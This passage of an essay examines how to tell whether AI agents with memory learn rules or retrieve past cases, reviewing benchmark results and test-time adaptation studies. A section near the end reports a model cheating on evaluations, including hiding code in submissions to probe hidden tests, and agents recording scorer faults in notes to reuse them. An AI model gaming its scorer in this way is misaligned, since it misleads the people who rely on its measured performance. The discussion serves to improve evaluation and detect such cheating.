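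If the next question is about keyboards, an agent that retrieves the headphone query and changes one word will be right. If it is about guitars, the headphone query will still be the closest match, but dividing by 100 will give a price a hundred times too low. An agent that has compared several queries and concluded that only Electronics uses cents will get both questions right. It will also be able to answer a question that resembles neither, such as how many products cost less than the delivery charge.

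To tell whether an agent has learned a rule or is retrieving similar cases, the experimenter needs some questions that resemble a stored case but require different treatment, and others that require a known rule but look unlike any stored case. An agent that relies on retrieving similar cases will do badly on both. The experimenter can also delete the most similar stored case before each question. If the score drops sharply, the agent was adapting that case. If it barely changes, the agent had either a rule or other stored cases that worked as well.

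The distinction between retrieving cases and learning a rule isn't always sharp, because a model that reads four retrieved cases side by side may work out the rule while answering, even though its memory contains no rule. An experimenter can limit this by retrieving one case at a time, or by choosing rules that no single case reveals. Poker and Cohort Studies in Continual Learning Bench have rules of that kind, and agents' poor gains on them are some evidence that agents in mid-2026 were better at keeping cases and facts than at combining them.

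### How simple retrieval compares with elaborate memory

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, turned ten existing datasets into sequences of tasks and tested more than ten kinds of memory on them. Their simple baseline, ExpRAG, stores each task with the agent's answer and whether it was correct. For a new task, it finds the four most similar records and puts them in the prompt. Their more elaborate method, ReMem, also lets the agent reason about the retrieved records and discard unhelpful ones before it acts. These are the average success rates on four interactive datasets, which include household chores and simulated science experiments:

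| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no stored memory) | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Mem0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ExpRecent (condensed records of recent tasks) | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| ExpRAG | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| ReMem | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Simple retrieval (ExpRAG) beat every existing memory system in the comparison and lost only to ReMem, the researchers' own method. ExpRecent supplies the most recent past cases instead of the most similar ones, so the gap of 0.05 to 0.07 between it and ExpRAG roughly measures what similarity search adds. ReMem's lead may partly reflect extra computation, because it can reason and prune several times before each action. It finished household tasks in 11.5 steps on average, against 22.6 for a baseline without retrieval, but it did not necessarily use fewer tokens.

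On single questions, ExpRAG raised Claude's average accuracy from 0.54 to 0.59 and Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.60. Its most consistent gains were on ToolBench, where the model has to choose and fill in a call to a software service and an earlier call is a good template. It gained almost nothing on competition mathematics. ReMem's advantage was larger on datasets whose tasks were more alike, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. With only about ten datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so only Gemini's is. Still, this pattern would result from retrieval but not from a general improvement in reasoning.

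How an agent responds to failed attempts is also evidence about the mechanism. When Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts along with successful ones, ExpRAG's success on household chores with Gemini fell from 0.59 to 0.25. An agent that imitates past attempts gains nothing from failed ones. In the hidden-rule games of Learn2Play Bench, by contrast, ignoring failures seemed to hurt performance.

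Newer work has found less benefit from retrieval. *VibeMemBench* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has 111 coding tasks from 90 repositories, with 3,634 records of earlier work on those repositories. Four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-Mem) each processed the earlier work and supplied one record per task to three models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of memory system and model, the agent did no better than without memory, and in the other it gained only 2.0 points.

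Two of the four systems inserted raw stretches of old transcripts, and the other two inserted facts extracted by a language model. Neither approach worked. The researchers blamed the form of the record for 69% of the 231 cases where memory did harm. In those cases, the system had found relevant history but had lost the fix or buried it in text. Two language models that repeated the classification often disagreed about this category, though they too attributed most of the harm to the records. Deleting the lines that looked like stray instructions helped about as much as deleting the same number of lines at random, which suggests that length caused much of the harm. However, the researchers chose these cases because they had gone badly, so some would probably have improved on a rerun anyway.

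Evo-Memory and VibeMemBench probably have different results because chores repeat and most bugs don't. Agents also had less to gain from memory on the coding tasks. In 42% of cases, the model solved the task in all four tries without memory, so a record could only lower its success rate.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, also found little benefit from adding a memory system to an untrained model. Their agents work on shopping, coding, web research and machine-learning tasks and can keep ordinary files. A small model's average success rose from 17.4% to 19.7% with Mem0 and to 17.8% with Letta Code. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 54.4% with plain files, while one trained with six special memory tools reached 25.3%. The second model tried its tools in 53 of 261,941 responses, so its score is weak evidence of how well the tools work when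 an agent does use them.

### Changing what is in the memory

The wiped copy shows whether memory helps, and changing the memory's contents can show why. Luo and colleagues altered the agent's saved files at the first point in a run where the harness replaced its context and left it only those files. Blanking the files lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5.

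The second figure is more useful because it rules out the possibility that any text in the file would have worked as well. About four-fifths of the notes' benefit depended on their being about the right task. The remaining 2.6 points could be noise or a benefit of having any notes at all. But the drop was largest in the shopping tasks, where the environment clears the conversation between sessions and the notes hold the customer's requirements. Without them, the agent lacks the information it needs for the next purchase. The experiment therefore shows that the agent uses its notes, but it is weaker evidence that the notes contain lessons. The Meituan experiment, which deleted notes midway but kept the agent's code, comes closer to isolating the effect of lessons.

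Irrelevant text can lower performance by itself, so an empty memory isn't always the right baseline. VibeMemBench gave three models a fixed passage of everyday sentences in place of a useful record, and their success rates fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points compared with no memory. The passage wasn't the same length as the records, so it's not entirely clear what the control ruled out. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the same stored memory on two sets of tasks. The memory helped in 50 of 139 cases (36.0%) where it was relevant to the answer and in 6.8% of matched cases where it wasn't. Because the text is identical in both sets, its length can't explain the difference. Without the memory, the agents succeeded in 11.5% and 14.4% of cases, so they had similar room to improve in both sets.

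Controls of this kind sometimes fail to find the expected effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) studied robot-control models, which gained modestly from reading their memory in one setting. In a separate test, the robot had to remember a colour, and the researchers swapped its stored record for another. Swapping in a record with a different colour changed 14.2% of outcomes, and swapping in one with the same colour changed 13.1%. Even the smallest possible numerical change to the memory changed 11.9%. Because the outcomes were sensitive to any disturbance, the researchers could not show that the robots used the colour. Experiments that swap an agent's notes should therefore include a swap that preserves the facts.

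Giving one agent's notes to a fresh agent tests whether the lesson is really in the notes. VibeMemBench did something close to this. A language model condensed earlier work into short records that give a type of bug, its cause, the pattern of the fix and a reusable lesson. The researchers kept tasks for which some record had helped one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then gave those records to five other models:

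| Model | Tasks solved without memory (%) | Change with the record (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8 | +4.5 | −0.2 to +9.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8 | +3.6 | −0.9 to +8.1 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0 | +2.4 | −2.3 to +7.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 79.1 | +1.1 | −2.9 to +5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 0.0 | −5.6 to +5.9 |

Every interval includes zero, but none of the five models did worse, and all five took fewer steps. The design favored memory in two ways. The researchers chose tasks where a useful record existed, and the model that wrote each record could see the new task's description and pick out the relevant lesson, which an agent taking notes in advance can't do. A gain of at most 4.5 points under these conditions suggests that lessons from one bug help little with the next, or that the models could already work out most of them.

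An agent's notes can also be compared with an expert's advice, since notes that beat a blank page may still be far worse than what a practitioner would have written in an hour. Neither Luo and colleagues nor VibeMemBench made this comparison. The nearest evidence comes from Epoch AI's board game, where the strategy guide added a few objectives and so, later, did ten playthroughs of practice. But the models and versions of the test were different, so we can't tell from these gains whether practice taught the agents as much as the guide would have. Running the same model with no notes, its own notes and the guide would settle this with only one more group of runs.

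### Learning in context, in weights or in both

All of these agents had frozen weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when an agent's weights can change as well. The experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and four streams of related tasks, with 109 tasks in all. The agent first made 16 parallel attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them. It then made further attempts at the same task, which gave it more experience but did not count toward its score.

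Some versions kept complete records of earlier attempts in context, up to about 76,000 tokens. Others updated a small set of added weights after each round. One way of doing so was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average of their group. The researchers tested 14 versions with five task orders each. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the context policy with the highest average (keep successful attempts until the space is full), for GRPO, and for the two together:

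| Stream | No adaptation | Context only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| 21 file-system tasks in AppWorld | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| 44 faulty queries to one financial database | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

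Context alone added 20.6 points and weight updates alone added 8.2. If the two had taught the agent different things, combining them should have added nearly 29 points, but it added 22.8. The agent could apparently get most of the gain from weight updates by rereading its past attempts instead. The 2.2 points from adding GRPO to this context policy are uncertain. It improved 13 or 14 of the 20 pairings of stream and task order, a split that chance alone would produce 10% to 25% of the time. GRPO helped much more clearly with a policy that also kept failed attempts, where it added 6.3 points and improved all 20 pairings. The other training method, in which the model learns to imitate what it would do after seeing a successful attempt or feedback, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone.

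With its history in context, the agent also looked up the AppWorld documentation less and less until it almost stopped, and it searched the xarray code less. On the database stream, it increasingly submitted queries without trying them first, and its wrong submissions rose along with its correct ones. It seems to have extended the habit of skipping familiar steps to steps that each new task still required. Adding GRPO made the agent try its queries first again, while its lookups on the other tasks stayed low. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they did not test whether the extra checking caused the better scores.

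To find out whether the learning was stored in memory or in the weights, they took agents that had learned in both ways and removed either the memory or the weight changes. On the xarray bugs, one agent solved 43.8% of its tasks with both, 32.1% with only its changed weights and 23.6% with only its memory. On AppWorld, the same kind of agent kept most of its performance with only its memory, but did worse than the original model with only its changed weights. So the learning is not always stored in the same place. The agents had also attempted these tasks before, and may have memorised some solutions.

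They then moved each agent's memory to the other streams. Memory from any of the other three raised success on the xarray bugs and lowered it on AppWorld. Records of database repairs and laboratory measurements contain nothing about xarray, so some of the agent's gain on the bugs must have come from something more general. The original model often failed to submit within 40 turns, and examples of finished work may have taught it to finish. This is the "better prompt" explanation, which can be tested with another stream's memory and no new data.

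Much of the average gain of 20.5 points on AppWorld may come from adapting stored solutions. Its 21 tasks are built from seven templates with three variants each, so in any order, 14 tasks follow another variant of the same template. The 44 database tasks, where the gain was only 4.2 points, may be a better guide to less repetitive work. Scoring the first task from each template separately would show how much the repetition matters.

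The results also come from one small model that did not reason at length before acting. The agent could learn from 32 attempts at each task, with a reliable grader to pick out the good ones, while an agent at work might have one attempt and vague feedback. I think the study is fair evidence that rereading experience currently works better than training on it, at least over streams of 20 to 40 tasks. On the xarray bugs, under the policies that also kept failed attempts, the agent ended with only three to six of the 21 earlier tasks in its context, yet it solved 36% to 39% of the bugs, against 21.8% with changed weights. Much longer streams may still favour changing the weights, because the context will hold a smaller and smaller share of the experience.

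### When the agent learns the scorer

An agent can also improve by learning how its work is scored. The ordinary control, a copy of the agent with its memory wiped, does not catch this and makes the error worse. An agent that finds a fault in the scorer can write it down and use it on every later problem, while the wiped copy has to find it again each time, so the gain looks like steady learning about the task.

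Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent honestly solves 40% of problems throughout a sequence of 20. On the fifth problem, it discovers a fault that gives it full marks, and it uses the fault from then on. Its wiped copy never finds the fault. The result then depends on how the experimenter counts the 16 dishonest solutions. METR (2026) faced the same choice in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol:

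| Treatment of cheating | Gain in the invented example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | −0.32 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 0.00 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | +0.48 | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating among the public models that METR had evaluated in its usual harness. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long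 tasks. METR already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

None of the treatments shows what the agent would have done on those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the tasks, and discarding them leaves an unrepresentative set. It is better to fix the fault and run both copies again. Where that isn't practical, the experimenter can keep a second set of tests whose results the agent never sees, and compare the two scores over time. If the agent is learning the task, both should rise. If the visible score rises while the hidden one stays flat, that is a sign of possible cheating, as is a sudden jump on problems that have little in common.

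Reading transcripts also helps, but the experimenter should read the notes too. METR believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, and a note that records a fault may act much like an instruction to exploit it. The copy with memory could therefore cheat more often even if the underlying model is no more inclined to cheat. Detection is also imperfect, so a low rate of detected cheating is less reassuring than a hidden score that keeps pace with the visible one.

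### Does better retrieval count as learning?

If the controls rule out every explanation except retrieval, the agent is improving because it fetches the right past case more often, without having formed a general rule. People disagree about whether to call this learning.

One argument for counting retrieval as learning is that a company whose agent closes tickets faster in its fifth week doesn't much care whether the agent reasons from principles or finds last month's fix. VibeMemBench likewise judges a memory by whether the resulting code passes its tests, not by whether the system fetched a record that someone had marked as correct. People also learn this way. An experienced mechanic, for example, may mostly recognise faults she has seen before. A fetched case also has an advantage over a rule, because a user can open the record and check it.

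Wei and colleagues take the opposite view. They complain that agents "remember what was said but not what was learned", and contrast an agent that recalls the solution to one quadratic equation with one that recalls the formula for solving them all. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly sorts benchmarks by whether their design can support a claim about learning from experience or only about retrieving stored information.

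The mechanism matters most for predicting what happens on longer tasks, because fetching and rules improve at different rates. Suppose a job consists of 200 kinds of problem that come up equally often. After *n* problems, the chance that the next one has a precedent is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

which is 39% after 100 problems and over 99% after 1,000. In such a job, an agent that only fetches will eventually do almost everything well. But if a fifth of the problems are always of a new kind, as may happen in research or in a growing company, fetching can never help with that fifth. An agent that forms rules could improve there too. A short test with many repeats would show the same gain for both agents, and extrapolating from it would badly overrate the one that fetches.

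I think retrieval should count as learning, because the definition used here requires only that accumulated experience make the agent do better. Experimenters could still report the gain on problems with a close precedent separately from the gain on problems without one, because a single figure would hide the difference. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent can weight the two gains by how repetitive the work is, while someone predicting how agents will handle a project of several months should look mainly at the gain on problems without a close precedent.
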